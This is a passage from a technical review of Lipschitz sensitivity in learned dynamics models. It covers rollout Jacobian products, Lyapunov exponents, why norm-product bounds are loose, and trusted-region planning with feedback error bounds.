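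Adversarial attacks provide a harder test. If an attack changes the label at a smaller distance than CLEVER's score, the estimated Lipschitz constant was too low. With the stronger of two attacks in Euclidean distance, this happened for 15% to 25% of the images on the image classifier Inception-v3, depending on the target label, and for at most 4% on two other large classifiers. An older extreme-value method, which fits slopes between pairs of points, did much worse. On a small digit classifier with random target labels, its estimate of the distance needed to change the label averaged 8.1. The attack changed the label at an average distance of only 1.8, and CLEVER's average score was 1.4.

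Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example is gradient masking, where a network's gradients give no useful information about how its output changes. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER samples so many points around the image that it probably escapes the masked region. That holds only if the region with informative gradients fills enough of the ball being sampled. The reply also concedes that CLEVER needs an extension for layers that round their inputs. Rounding makes the network a step function, with zero gradient almost everywhere and an infinite Lipschitz constant. A world model that rounds its latent codes has the same problem.

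Underestimating a Lipschitz constant matters most when a guarantee depends on the estimate. For example, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses Lipschitz continuity to extrapolate from visited states to unvisited ones.

### The product of Jacobians along a rollout

A planner is affected by the model's steepest place only if its rollouts pass near it. For a given rollout, let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of the model with respect to the state at step $t$, with the planned action held fixed. By the chain rule, a small change to the first state changes the state after $T$ steps by that change multiplied by

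$$P_T = J_{T-1}\,J_{T-2}\cdots J_0$$

The spectral norm of $P_T$ is the rollout's realised sensitivity in the worst direction. Its growth rate per step is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda_T = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln \|P_T\|_2$$

A value of 0.1 means that the worst small error grows by about 10% per step on average. As $T$ increases, $\lambda_T$ approaches the maximal Lyapunov exponent for almost every starting state, under conditions that *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) sets out. Lyapunov exponents do not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, so in the long run the choice of units no longer matters. The toy model of position and velocity from the first section shows how quickly its effect fades:

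| Steps | $\lambda_T$, velocity in m/s | $\lambda_T$, velocity in dm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.49 |
| 5 | −0.09 | −0.52 |
| 25 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| Limit | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Computing $P_T$ does not require storing any Jacobian, because automatic differentiation can multiply a Jacobian by a vector directly, with about as much computation as running the network again. Power iteration on the whole product pushes a vector forward through all $T$ steps, pulls the result back with the transposed Jacobians (ordinary backpropagation through the rollout), and repeats. To estimate only the growth rate, one can carry a single random vector forward, rescale it to length 1 after every step, and average the logarithms of its lengths before rescaling. Over a long rollout the vector turns towards the direction that grows fastest.

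The state must include everything that the model feeds back to itself, such as the memory of a recurrent network. If the model is stochastic, the random draws must stay fixed, or the measurement mixes sensitivity with noise. If a policy chooses the actions, each Jacobian must include the policy's response to the state. The measurement then includes stabilising feedback, which the formula $K_s + K_\pi K_a$ leaves out.

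One-step measurements can't replace the product. Consider a rollout that alternates between these two Jacobians:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, so a stability check based on eigenvalues would pass every step. Yet their product stretches one direction fourfold, and does so again every two steps. Pervez and Locatello (2026) attribute much of the error in long simulations to temporary growth of this kind in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*. They write that it can occur even when every step is contractive. That is true if "contractive" refers to eigenvalues, but not if it refers to spectral norms, because a product of matrices with norms below 1 also has a norm below 1.

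### The worst direction and the model's actual errors

The largest singular value of $P_T$ is the factor by which it stretches an error in the worst direction. For a random direction, the root-mean-square stretch is the Frobenius norm of $P_T$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the state dimension. If the state has 64 dimensions and $P_T$ has one singular value of 8 and 63 of 0.5, the worst stretch is 8 and the root-mean-square stretch is 1.12. A few random vectors are enough to estimate the root-mean-square stretch, but they will hardly ever reveal the worst case.

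The model's errors are not random either. Let $e_t$ be the model's one-step error at the true state of step $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ the difference between the predicted and true states. To first order,

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} \approx J_t\,\varepsilon_t + e_t$$

with the Jacobian taken at the true state. In the 64-dimensional example, the stretch of the first error could be anything from 0.5 to 8, depending on its direction. It also matters whether successive errors agree. If a one-dimensional model has slope 1 and one-step errors of size 0.01, then 25 errors of the same sign add up to 0.25, while random signs typically give about 0.05.

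Running the model against a recorded trajectory shows how large the error becomes. The linear formula helps explain that error by separating what each step introduces from the growth of earlier errors. *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) makes this separation, and warns that Jacobians along the true trajectory do not capture the exact evolution of errors along the predicted one. The approximation fails once the two trajectories are far enough apart for their Jacobians to differ.

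For planning, the most useful sensitivity is that of the predicted return. Since the return is a single number, one backward pass through the rollout gives its gradient with respect to every intermediate state. Multiplying each gradient by the one-step error at that state and summing gives a first-order estimate of the error in the return. An error that no later reward depends on adds nothing to this estimate, however much the dynamics amplify it.

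### Measurements of trained models

Most published measurements come from small models or simulations of physical systems. For the Moving-MNIST video model described in the first section, Bhand and Joshi also measured the mean spectral radius (the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue) of the one-step Jacobian. After six epochs without the multi-step penalty, it was 1.29. Compounded over 20 steps, this would stretch distances 163-fold, but the 95th percentile of the measured 20-step ratios was also 1.29. Raising a one-step figure to a power can therefore be very misleading, although part of the difference here comes from the method, since the ratios use pairs of separate states in random directions.

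Without the multi-step penalty, the 20-step ratio also depended on the size of the latent space, averaging 0.91 with 16 latent dimensions and 4.96 with 128. Lower sensitivity did not lead to better plans on Pendulum, the one control task where Bhand and Joshi tested this. The penalty reduced the ratio there, but the average return fell from −713 to −756. The fall could be chance, since each setting had three training runs and the returns without the penalty had a spread of 62.

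Biswas (2026), in *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models*, compared one-step Jacobians with the growth of small perturbations over whole rollouts for five architectures. The models predicted the latent codes of two chaotic systems, a one-dimensional equation for turbulence-like waves and a two-dimensional fluid flow. The LSTM, a recurrent network, looked the most stable on the true trajectories, where its median spectral radius was below 1, but it had among the fastest growth in rollouts. The two models that compute each new state by adding a small change to the old one had spectral radii near 1 and the slowest growth.

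Biswas suggests that the LSTM's large one-step errors carry it away from the true trajectory, to states where it is more sensitive. Another possible explanation is that he differentiated only with respect to the current latent code, so the Jacobian omits errors that travel through the LSTM's memory, while the rollout measurement includes them. Either effect would make the one-step figure underestimate the sensitivity along a rollout.

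In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate, so an accurate model must have a positive Lyapunov exponent, and a contracting model has learned the wrong dynamics. Some researchers therefore use Lyapunov exponents to check a model against the real system. *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* does this because a model can follow one trajectory well for some time and still behave quite differently from the real system in the long run.

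A model can predict accurately and still have inaccurate Jacobians. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) computed the Lyapunov exponents of models trained on noisy data from chaotic systems, and found that ordinary training recovered them poorly when the noise was large. The negative exponents, which describe directions in which the system contracts, were the hardest to recover. Trajectories spread out very little in those directions, so the data contain almost no information about how the model should respond to a change along them. A planner depends on those responses when it reaches states outside the data.

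### Where to sample

Sampling from the training data measures the model's sensitivity where it had examples to fit. Sampling states that the current policy visits gives a better estimate for the rollouts used to train that policy. A planner needs a wider sample because its choice depends on every plan it compares, including those it rejects. Suppose one random plan in 1,000 passes through a region where the model wrongly predicts arrival at the goal. A planner that compares 3,000 random plans has a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and will then probably choose it. A test on 1,000 random plans has a 37% chance of missing the region entirely.

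*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different measurements predict success at planning. The experiments used image-based world models trained on a navigation task and on PushT, a task of pushing an object into place, with two training losses and three runs per combination. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 sampled plans at a time. On PushT, three models had similar one-step validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of trials. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. The correlation with success was 0.62 for a score of how well predicted rollouts matched real ones on states the planner could reach.

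The direction of this result makes sense, but the evidence is weak. With the twelve runs the paper lists, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.6 to 0.6 for the validation loss and 0.1 to 0.9 for the score, so they overlap. You et al. also report that choosing models by the score worked no better than choosing them by success. The score measures error, not sensitivity, and computing it requires real outcomes for the planner's candidate actions.

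You and colleagues also measured sensitivity by perturbing the model's input off the training data. The model amplified these perturbations by a factor of about 10 to 11 for all four combinations of task and loss. This factor rose during training even as the one-step error fell to about 0.01, because no training example constrained it. But it hardly differed between models, and they do not claim that it predicts which run will succeed. Ordinary errors cannot grow tenfold at every step, because they would then grow by a factor of 100,000 over the planner's five-step plans, and the models still solved close to 90% of the tasks.

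A gradient planner that can adjust intermediate states, like the one in the first section that found false shortcuts to the goal, is a much harsher test. By adjusting states, Psenka and colleagues could steer image-based world models towards almost any output, not only the goal. Such a planner in effect performs gradient ascent on the model's sensitivity, starting from the states in its plan. An ordinary rollout never visits these altered states, because each of its states is an output of the model. A model can therefore be usable with a planner that only samples actions, yet easy to exploit for one that also adjusts states.

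Their experiments on Push-T with 40-step plans are consistent with this, although they measure success under the learned model. A planner that optimised states and actions together through the model succeeded in 15.0% of trials, while the cross-entropy method, which uses no gradients, succeeded in 61.4%. For their own planner, blocking the gradients through the state input raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%. The planner still uses those gradients every 100 iterations, when it runs an ordinary rollout from the real starting state and improves the actions by backpropagating through all the steps. Without this correction, success fell to 1.6%. The state gradients were evidently still useful along an ordinary rollout, even though the planner could exploit them at states it was free to alter.

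## Why the global bound is so far above what is observed

A norm-product bound can exceed the sensitivity measured along a rollout by many orders of magnitude. Some of the excess arises because the product overestimates the model's true Lipschitz constant, and some because the model is steeper at inputs the rollout never reaches. The rest comes from raising a one-step bound to the power of the rollout's length.

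For a rollout of $T$ steps, let $U$ be the computed one-step bound, $K$ the true global constant, and $M$ the largest Jacobian norm at the states the rollout visits. The realised sensitivity is $\|P_T\|$, the norm of the product of the rollout's Jacobians. The gap then splits into three ratios, none of which can be below 1:

$$\frac{U^T}{\|P_T\|} = \left(\frac{U}{K}\right)^{T} \times \left(\frac{K}{M}\right)^{T} \times \frac{M^T}{\|P_T\|}$$

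Suppose $U = 3$, $K = 2$ and $M = 1.618$, and that 25 steps stretch the worst direction by a total factor of 25.04. The values 1.618 and 25.04 come from an example worked out below.

| Ratio | Per step | Over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound to true constant | 1.5 | 25,251 |
| True constant to largest norm on visited states | 1.24 | 200 |
| Compounded one-step norm to realised sensitivity | | 6,700 |

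Together the ratios come to about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$, although the one-step bound is less than twice the largest norm along the rollout. A better algorithm for computing $U$ can reduce only the first ratio, so it matters which ratio makes the bound loose.

### Slack in the calculation

Kuang and colleagues trace the slack in the norm product to four causes and build a small network for each. One is dead neurons, which never switch on for any input:

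$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$$

Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, while the norm product is a million. LipSDP can't give a smaller bound than the norm product because it ignores biases, and with a bias of 1 on the second neuron, the same weights would give a slope of −1,000,000 for $x$ between 0 and one millionth.

A second construction shows why this slack is hard to remove. It feeds the output $u$ of an earlier neuron into

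$$\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b - a - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - a)\big)$$

which responds to $u$ only while $u$ is between $a$ and $b$. If $\alpha$ is a million, the sensitivity of the whole network depends on whether any input can bring $u$ into that range. Questions of this kind make exact computation NP-hard, so every fast method has to assume the worst about some of them.

Biases also decide whether the neurons within a layer add up or cancel. Take an even number $d$ of neurons with alternating signs:

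$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (-1)^i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_i)$$

Both weight vectors have norm $\sqrt d$, so the norm product is $d$. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and $f$ is 0 everywhere. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only half of the neurons are active when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Their contributions to the slope all have the same sign, so the slope there has size $d/2$. For 100 neurons, the norm product is 100 in both cases, while the true constant is 0 in the first and 50 in the second. The two networks have the same weights, so any valid upper bound computed from the weights alone must be at least 50 for both.

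A less contrived example has random signs and biases spread along the line. As $x$ increases, the neurons switch on one at a time and each changes the slope by +1 or −1, so the slope follows a random walk. For 100 neurons, the largest absolute slope is typically about 12, an eighth of the norm product. If the bound is loose by a similar factor at every layer of a deep network, the total looseness grows exponentially with depth.

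The scale of a neuron's weights is also arbitrary, and bad scaling inflated the norm product of the two-neuron network in an earlier section. Bad scaling does not affect the LipSDP-Neuron bound, because the separate multiplier for each neuron absorbs the scale. It can still loosen the LipSDP-Layer bound, which has only one multiplier per layer.

The remaining cause is ill-conditioned weight matrices, whose largest singular value is far above their smallest non-zero one. The ratio of the two is the condition number. In this product each layer undoes the other:

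$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norms multiply to 100 and the constant is 1. Layers don't need to cancel this neatly for the norm product to fail; the misalignment described in the first section is enough. Random matrices show how fast the slack builds up. Consider wide square matrices of independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that each preserves the length of a typical vector. Each has a spectral norm of about 2, and a standard result in random matrix theory puts the norm of a product of $L$ of them at about

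$$\sqrt{\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}}$$

For 100 layers this is 16.5. The norm product is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

### Steep places outside the data

Even a perfect algorithm, one that returned $K$ itself, could give a number far above anything a rollout meets. Suppose the training states all lie between −1 and 1, and the learned model is

$$s' = 0.9s + 50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1.2)$$

The slope is 0.9 on the training data and 50.9 above $s = 1.2$. The extra neuron is off for every training example, so the prediction loss has zero gradient with respect to its weights and training never corrects them. The neuron isn't dead in the sense used above, because some states do switch it on. The high bound therefore reflects the model's real sensitivity at states such as $s = 1.3$, which will harm any plan that leads there.

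For a model with image inputs, the global constant also covers every possible array of pixels, nearly all of which look like noise. Standard self-attention has no finite global constant, so the second ratio is infinite, yet Khromov and Singh measured ordinary finite Jacobian norms for a vision transformer at real images.

The two-input classifier from the previous section is a rare case where we can estimate the first two ratios separately. Its norm product is 389.1. The largest Jacobian norm found by dense sampling is 144.2, and sampling a square twice as wide did not raise it. The largest at the training points is 135.8. The first ratio is therefore about 2.7, and the second is only about 1.06.

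Their other tests, on image classifiers, support the same conclusion. They perturbed the training images of six convolutional networks by up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance, using an attack meant to increase the loss. The largest Jacobian norm changed by at most 6%, and it fell in three of the networks. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs of fully connected networks also made little difference.

All of these points are fairly close to data, but a planner may not stay close. The image-based world models that You et al. tested (see the previous section) amplified off-data perturbations about tenfold. The second ratio may well be larger for dynamics models than for classifiers, but nobody seems to have measured it for a dynamics model of realistic size.

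### From one step to a whole rollout

The third ratio can be large even for a linear model, where the norm is exact and the Jacobian is the same everywhere. Consider an object that moves at constant velocity, with a time step of 1. Its position increases by its velocity at each step:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{25} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 25 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

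The norm of $A$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Raising it to the 25th power gives a bound of 167,761 on the norm of $A^{25}$, but the actual norm is 25.04. An error in velocity shifts the position by the same amount at every step, so the position error grows linearly, and an error in position alone doesn't grow.

The compounded bound is far above the observed error because it assumes that the error points in the direction $A$ stretches most before every step. That direction is $(1, 1.618)$, which is mostly velocity. One step turns this vector into $(2.618, 1.618)$, which is mostly position, and the next two steps stretch it by only 1.473 and 1.339.

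Changing the units removes most of this gap. If velocity is in units of 0.1, the off-diagonal entry of $A$ becomes 0.1 and the norm falls to 1.051, which compounds to 3.49 over 25 steps. Converting back multiplies the bound by 10, because a velocity error of 1 in the old unit is 10 in the new one, so the bound in the original units is about 35. The best unit, 0.08, gives 34.0. For a rollout of any length $T$, the best unit gives a bound of about $1.36\,T$, while the true stretch is close to $T$ once the rollout is more than a few steps long. The change of units helps because the conversion factor applies only once, however long the rollout is.

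In a nonlinear model, the steepest step may also be rare. If a robot's foot touches the ground once in 25 steps, the Jacobian norm might be 5 at that step and 1 at the others. Compounding the maximum gives $5^{25}$, about $3 \times 10^{17}$, while multiplying the norms at each step gives 5. Using a separate norm for each step removes this part of the third ratio. The part that comes from changing directions remains, and reducing it requires either better units or multiplying the Jacobians themselves before taking the norm.

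### How large the gap is in trained networks

Kuang and colleagues write that observed looseness ranges from a factor of $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$. The larger figure refers to an experiment in which Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 100 hidden layers and random, untrained weights. They compared bounds with each other because nobody can compute the true constant of such a network. A factor of $10^{20}$ over 100 layers is only 1.58 per layer, less than one would expect from the random matrices above.

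The smaller figure is weaker evidence about Lipschitz constants, because Kuang and colleagues attribute it to Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, which is about how far one can perturb an input before a classifier might change its label. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) gives a factor of similar size that is easier to interpret. Its regional bounds are up to 100 times smaller than those of an earlier method, Fast-Lip, but this too compares two upper bounds. The gap is much smaller for networks small enough to compute the constant exactly. On the digit classifiers with 20 neurons per layer that Jordan and Dimakis solved, the norm product was about three times the true regional constant.

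Khromov and Singh made the broadest set of measurements. They tracked the norm product and the largest Jacobian norm at the training points, so the ratio between the two combines the first and second ratios.

They first trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short sequences derived from the MNIST digits. They describe the lower and upper bounds as drifting apart during training. The absolute difference does widen, but the change in the ratio of upper to lower bound depends on the network's width. With 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold, so the ratio barely changed. With 65,536 neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound only 10-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value.

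As expected, the gap widens with depth. For networks with 64 neurons per layer, the fitted growth rates imply that going from two hidden layers to five multiplies the ratio by about 13 before training and about 3.3 after. At least in these small networks, the bound loosens faster with depth when the weights are random than when they are trained, which is another reason not to treat the factor of $10^{20}$ as typical of trained models.

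For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier with residual connections, the product of layer norms exceeds the largest Jacobian norm measured on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by about 40 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 6 per layer. The norm product is already around $10^{27}$ before training, and in the last 30 of 90 epochs it grows about 16 times more than the measured norm does. Missing a few steep images can't explain a gap this large. For the smaller ResNet18, the largest norm was 249 on average over 200,000 random images and only rose to 279 over the full training set of about 1.2 million.

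We still can't tell how much of those 40 orders of magnitude is slack in the bound and how much is real steepness, because the true global constant of ResNet50 is unknown. Khromov and Singh attribute nearly all of it to slack, because mixing the steepest images raised the norm by less than a factor of two. That is plausible, but mixtures of photographs are a tiny part of the input space, and the norm could be larger elsewhere.

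Width has a less obvious effect. These are the largest Jacobian norms for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images:

| Channels in the first layer | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest norm at training images | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The values come from a single run, but averages over four runs show the same shape. The peak is near the width at which the network has as many parameters as there are training images, between 11 and 12 channels. Smaller networks can't fit every image, and those near the threshold can do so only with a highly irregular function. Larger networks can fit the data with a smoother one. The norm product rises and falls in a similar way here, though in very wide fully connected networks it eventually rises again. So a larger model is not necessarily rougher, even if its bound is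 higher.

Training with Adam on MNIST1D also led to far higher values of both numbers than training with plain stochastic gradient descent. All of these networks are classifiers, and Khromov and Singh list reinforcement learning among the areas still to examine.

### Whether the bound has to be loose

Kuang and colleagues dispute the usual conclusion that the norm product is hopelessly loose. Many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function, and their norm products can differ enormously. Penalising the norm product steers training towards the sets with small products, which ordinary training does not favour.

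Their argument is simplest for deep linear networks. Suppose several square weight matrices must multiply to the identity. The product of their norms is then at least 1, the norm of the identity. Kuang and colleagues prove that it equals 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning each is a scaled rotation or reflection. For any layer, the other layers together must invert it, so the product of their norms is at least the norm of its inverse. The full norm product is therefore at least as large as every layer's condition number. In the two-layer example above, the norm product and each layer's condition number are 100.

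Minimising the norm product while holding the function fixed thus makes the bound exact, for this map and for any other linear map $A$. $A$ can be factored into $L$ layers whose singular values are the $L$-th roots of those of $A$, and the norms of these layers multiply to exactly the norm of $A$. The theorem identifies the minimum but does not prove that gradient descent reaches it.

With ReLU, a penalty can remove slack that comes from a wasteful choice of weights, but some functions have slack in every version that the architecture allows. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a norm product of 3.16, but it equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which a single neuron can compute with a norm product of 1. The absolute value $|x|$ also has Lipschitz constant 1, but no ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute it with a norm product below 2. A neuron $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ with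 $w \neq 0$ changes the slope by $a|w|$ at its kink, and the slope of $|x|$ has to change from −1 to 1, so the sizes of these changes must add up to at least 2. The norm product is never smaller than that sum. LipSDP gives the exact value of 1 for $|x|$ written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

Kuang and colleagues cite evidence from trained networks, a side finding in Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that the norm product became tight under optimisation pressure. Leino and colleagues trained image classifiers with the global bound in the loss, because the bound determines how large a perturbation the classifier can provably withstand. The finding supports the idea that looseness isn't inevitable, but it comes from networks trained throughout to keep the bound small.

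Kuang and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on MNIST with a penalty of $\mu$ times its norm product. Every 200 steps they multiplied $\mu$ by the ratio of the current norm product to a chosen limit, which raised $\mu$ when the product was over the limit and lowered it when the product was under. They compared this network with one built from "sandwich" layers, whose weights satisfy the LipSDP condition by design. The penalised network reached a slightly lower training loss than the sandwich network for limits of about 60 and above, but its loss was 7.5 times higher at a limit of 10. This would be expected if some slack between the norm product and the true Lipschitz constant survives the penalty and raises the loss when the limit is tight, though they did not compute true constants to check. Test accuracy was above 98% for both networks at every limit. Their main proposal replaces ReLU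 with sine and cosine activations chosen to avoid the remaining slack.

To lower the bound, a regulariser has to act on the bound itself. Khromov and Singh penalised the largest Jacobian norm at the training points, recomputed every epoch, and found that test loss improved while the norm product hardly changed. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, isn't a substitute either. They trained ResNet50 with it and still found the gap of 40 orders of magnitude. ResNet50's normalisation layers undo changes in the scale of the weights before them, so shrinking those weights need not shrink the bound.

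For a dynamics model already trained without such a penalty, the argument implies that a nearly equivalent model with a better bound may exist, but it does not improve the bound on the current weights. Rescaling the weights after training leaves the function unchanged, but it lowered the norm product of Kuang and colleagues' digit classifier by only 18%. Going further requires retraining with the penalty. This produces a new model whose accuracy needs checking, and the penalty may have flattened steep behaviour that the environment really has.

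Training a model this way should improve the second ratio as well as the first, because a small global bound also limits the slope far from the data. It may not improve the third. A network that learned the position–velocity system perfectly, with no slack in its norm product, would still have a one-step bound of 1.618 in the original units and a 25-step bound of 167,761.

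## Bounding the model's error instead of the model

A smooth model can still be wrong. The n-step error bound needs a limit $\Delta$ on the one-step error at every state a plan may reach, and the model's own Lipschitz constant does not provide one. Let $f$ be the true dynamics, $g$ the learned dynamics, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the difference $f - g$ over state–action pairs. If the one-step error at a training point is $e$, then at a distance $d$ from that point

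$$\|f - g\| \le e + L d$$

because the difference can change by at most $Ld$ on the way there. With several training points nearby, the smallest of their bounds applies.

$L$ can be small even if both functions are steep, because their slopes can largely cancel. For $f(s) = 10s$ and $g(s) = 9.9s$, $L$ is 0.1, so at a distance of 0.5 from a point where the model is exact, the error is at most 0.05. If we knew only the separate constants, 10 and 9.9, we would have to allow for slopes of opposite sign. The constants would then add to 19.9, and the bound would be 9.95. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, call a bound based on the separate constants trivial. A small error does not guarantee a small $L$, though. The rippled model from an earlier section, $0.9s + 0.01\sin(110s)$, is never more than 0.01 away from the true dynamics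 $0.9s$, but its $L$ is 1.1.

Methods that bound a network's constant from its weights can't find $L$, because $f$ is the environment and has no weights. $L$ has to be estimated by sampling the real system, and samples can't give an upper bound. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) therefore constructs a lower confidence bound. Even a good estimate can take many samples. In the worst-case analysis of *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the chance that $N$ random samples miss the constant by more than a tolerance $\delta$ is at most $3\exp(-\kappa N \delta^{2n-1})$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\kappa$ depends only on $n$. With six state coordinates and six controls, halving the tolerance requires about 8 million ($2^{23}$) times as many samples for the same guarantee.

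### The trusted region

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, build a planner on the distance-to-data bound. They first drop the training points where the model's error is unusually high, then draw a ball of radius $r$ around each remaining state–action pair. The union of these balls is the trusted region. If $e$ is now the largest training error in the region, and $b$ the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest training point, the error anywhere in the region is at most

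$$\epsilon = e + L b$$

In their one-dimensional illustration, $e = 0.116$, $b = 0.363$ and $L = 0.192$, which gives $\epsilon = 0.186$.

To estimate $L$, they draw fresh samples from the region, compute the slope of the error between pairs of them, and extrapolate by fitting an extreme-value distribution to the largest slope in each batch. They then add a safety margin of 1.96 standard errors, meant to make the estimate at least as large as the true $L$ with probability 0.975. They can't fit gradient norms, as CLEVER does, because the true dynamics can't be differentiated.

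The method also requires $L$ to be below 1. The real state may land up to $\epsilon$ away from the predicted one, so a plan must stay at least $\epsilon$ inside the trusted region. Larger balls give more room, but each unit of extra radius can add $L$ to the error bound. If $L$ is below 1, the room grows faster than the error, and any radius above $e/(1-L)$ works. The planner can then accept a state–action pair once it finds one training point within $r - \epsilon$ of it. If the estimate of $L$ is 1 or more, the algorithm reports failure.

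### Feedback that stops errors from compounding

The learned model has the form $g(x,u) = g_0(x) + g_1(x)u$, which is linear in the control $u$. Suppose the plan passes through $x_k$ and then $x_{k+1}$, and the real system is at $\tilde x_k$, within $\epsilon$ of $x_k$. The controller solves

$$g_0(\tilde x_k) + g_1(\tilde x_k)\,\tilde u_k = x_{k+1}$$

for the action $\tilde u_k$ that, according to the model, leads exactly back to the plan. The model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, so the real system lands within $\epsilon$ of $x_{k+1}$, and the same argument covers the next step. The tracking error therefore never exceeds $\epsilon$, however long the plan. No power of $K$ appears, because each correction starts from the observed state and not from a prediction.

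This requires at least as many controls as state coordinates, and the robot must be able to carry out the correcting action. The planner checks this in advance for every state within $\epsilon$ of the plan, using the Lipschitz constants of $g_0$ and $g_1$. The model's own sensitivity therefore affects the size of the corrections, not the growth of the error. Both functions are known, so proven bounds on their Lipschitz constants are possible in principle. However, LipSDP did not scale to the networks Knuth and colleagues used, which had up to 4,000 hidden neurons, so they propose estimating these constants by sampling too.

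The proof seems to have a gap. The bound $\epsilon$ holds only if the corrected pair $(\tilde x_k, \tilde u_k)$ is in the trusted region. The planner's margin of $\epsilon$ allows for the change in the state, but the action also changes, and the two changes together can move the pair outside the region.

The planner is a rapidly exploring random tree. It starts from the initial state, tries random actions in the learned model, and adds a predicted state to the tree only if the state-action pair is far enough inside the trusted region, a correcting action exists, and no obstacle lies within $\epsilon$.

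The guarantee depends on three estimated constants. If each estimate is high enough with probability 0.975, and the estimates are independent, all three are high enough with probability $0.975^3 \approx 0.927$. This is the probability that the guarantee holds for every plan, not the fraction of plans that are safe. If any estimate is too low, the guarantee covers no plans. The figure is approximate because the theory behind the fit applies to infinitely large batches.

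### Quadrotor and robot arm

Both main experiments are simulations. The quadrotor has six state coordinates and six controls, and its model learned from 9 million transitions near hover, with another million set aside for estimating $L$. The Kuka arm has seven joints, and its model learned from 2,475 transitions, with 275 for estimating $L$. The estimates, including the margin, were 0.216 and 0.088. The baseline was a random-tree planner without the trusted region or the check for a correcting action. It used the same feedback law. In tests without obstacles, the largest tracking errors per run were:

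| | Quadrotor, 100 runs | Kuka arm, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit $\epsilon$ | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| Trusted-region planner, average | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Trusted-region planner, worst run | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| Baseline, average | 10.59 | 0.090 |
| Baseline, worst run | 153.26 | 1.265 |

The paper's text gives 0.011 for the quadrotor's worst run, which is still far below the limit.

With obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 plans without a collision. The arm, using a model trained on more data, completed 20 without a collision and reached its goal each time. Twenty collision-free runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The arm's worst tracking error, 0.107, was also close to the limit of 0.111. Knuth and colleagues show baseline plans that end in collisions but give no collision rate for the baseline, so we can't tell how many collisions the method prevents.

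The trusted region and the feedback work well only together. In a two-dimensional test system, the average tracking error for plans inside the region was 12.8 without feedback and 0.1 with it. For the quadrotor baseline, whose plans could leave the region, feedback raised the average tracking error from 4.3 to 10.6. The controller computes its corrections from the learned model, so the corrections are badly wrong where the model is.

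### Where the argument can fail

The samples have to cover the trusted region, which is hard in many dimensions. The arm's 275 points lie in a 14-dimensional space of states and controls and form only 137 separate pairs, which is very few for a fit to the maxima of large batches. Reusing points gives more pairs but breaks the independence that the theory requires.

Underestimating $L$ doesn't always do much harm. If every sample misses a strip like the one in the earlier example, 0.001 wide with a slope of 100, the estimate may be a hundred times too low, but crossing the strip adds only 0.1 to the error. That is still most of the quadrotor's margin of 0.134. Wider steep regions add more error, though samples are also more likely to land in them.

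Planning changes which states the robot visits, but a valid $L$ applies throughout the trusted region. If the estimate of $L$ is too low, a planner that compares many paths can again select those where the model makes rare mistakes.

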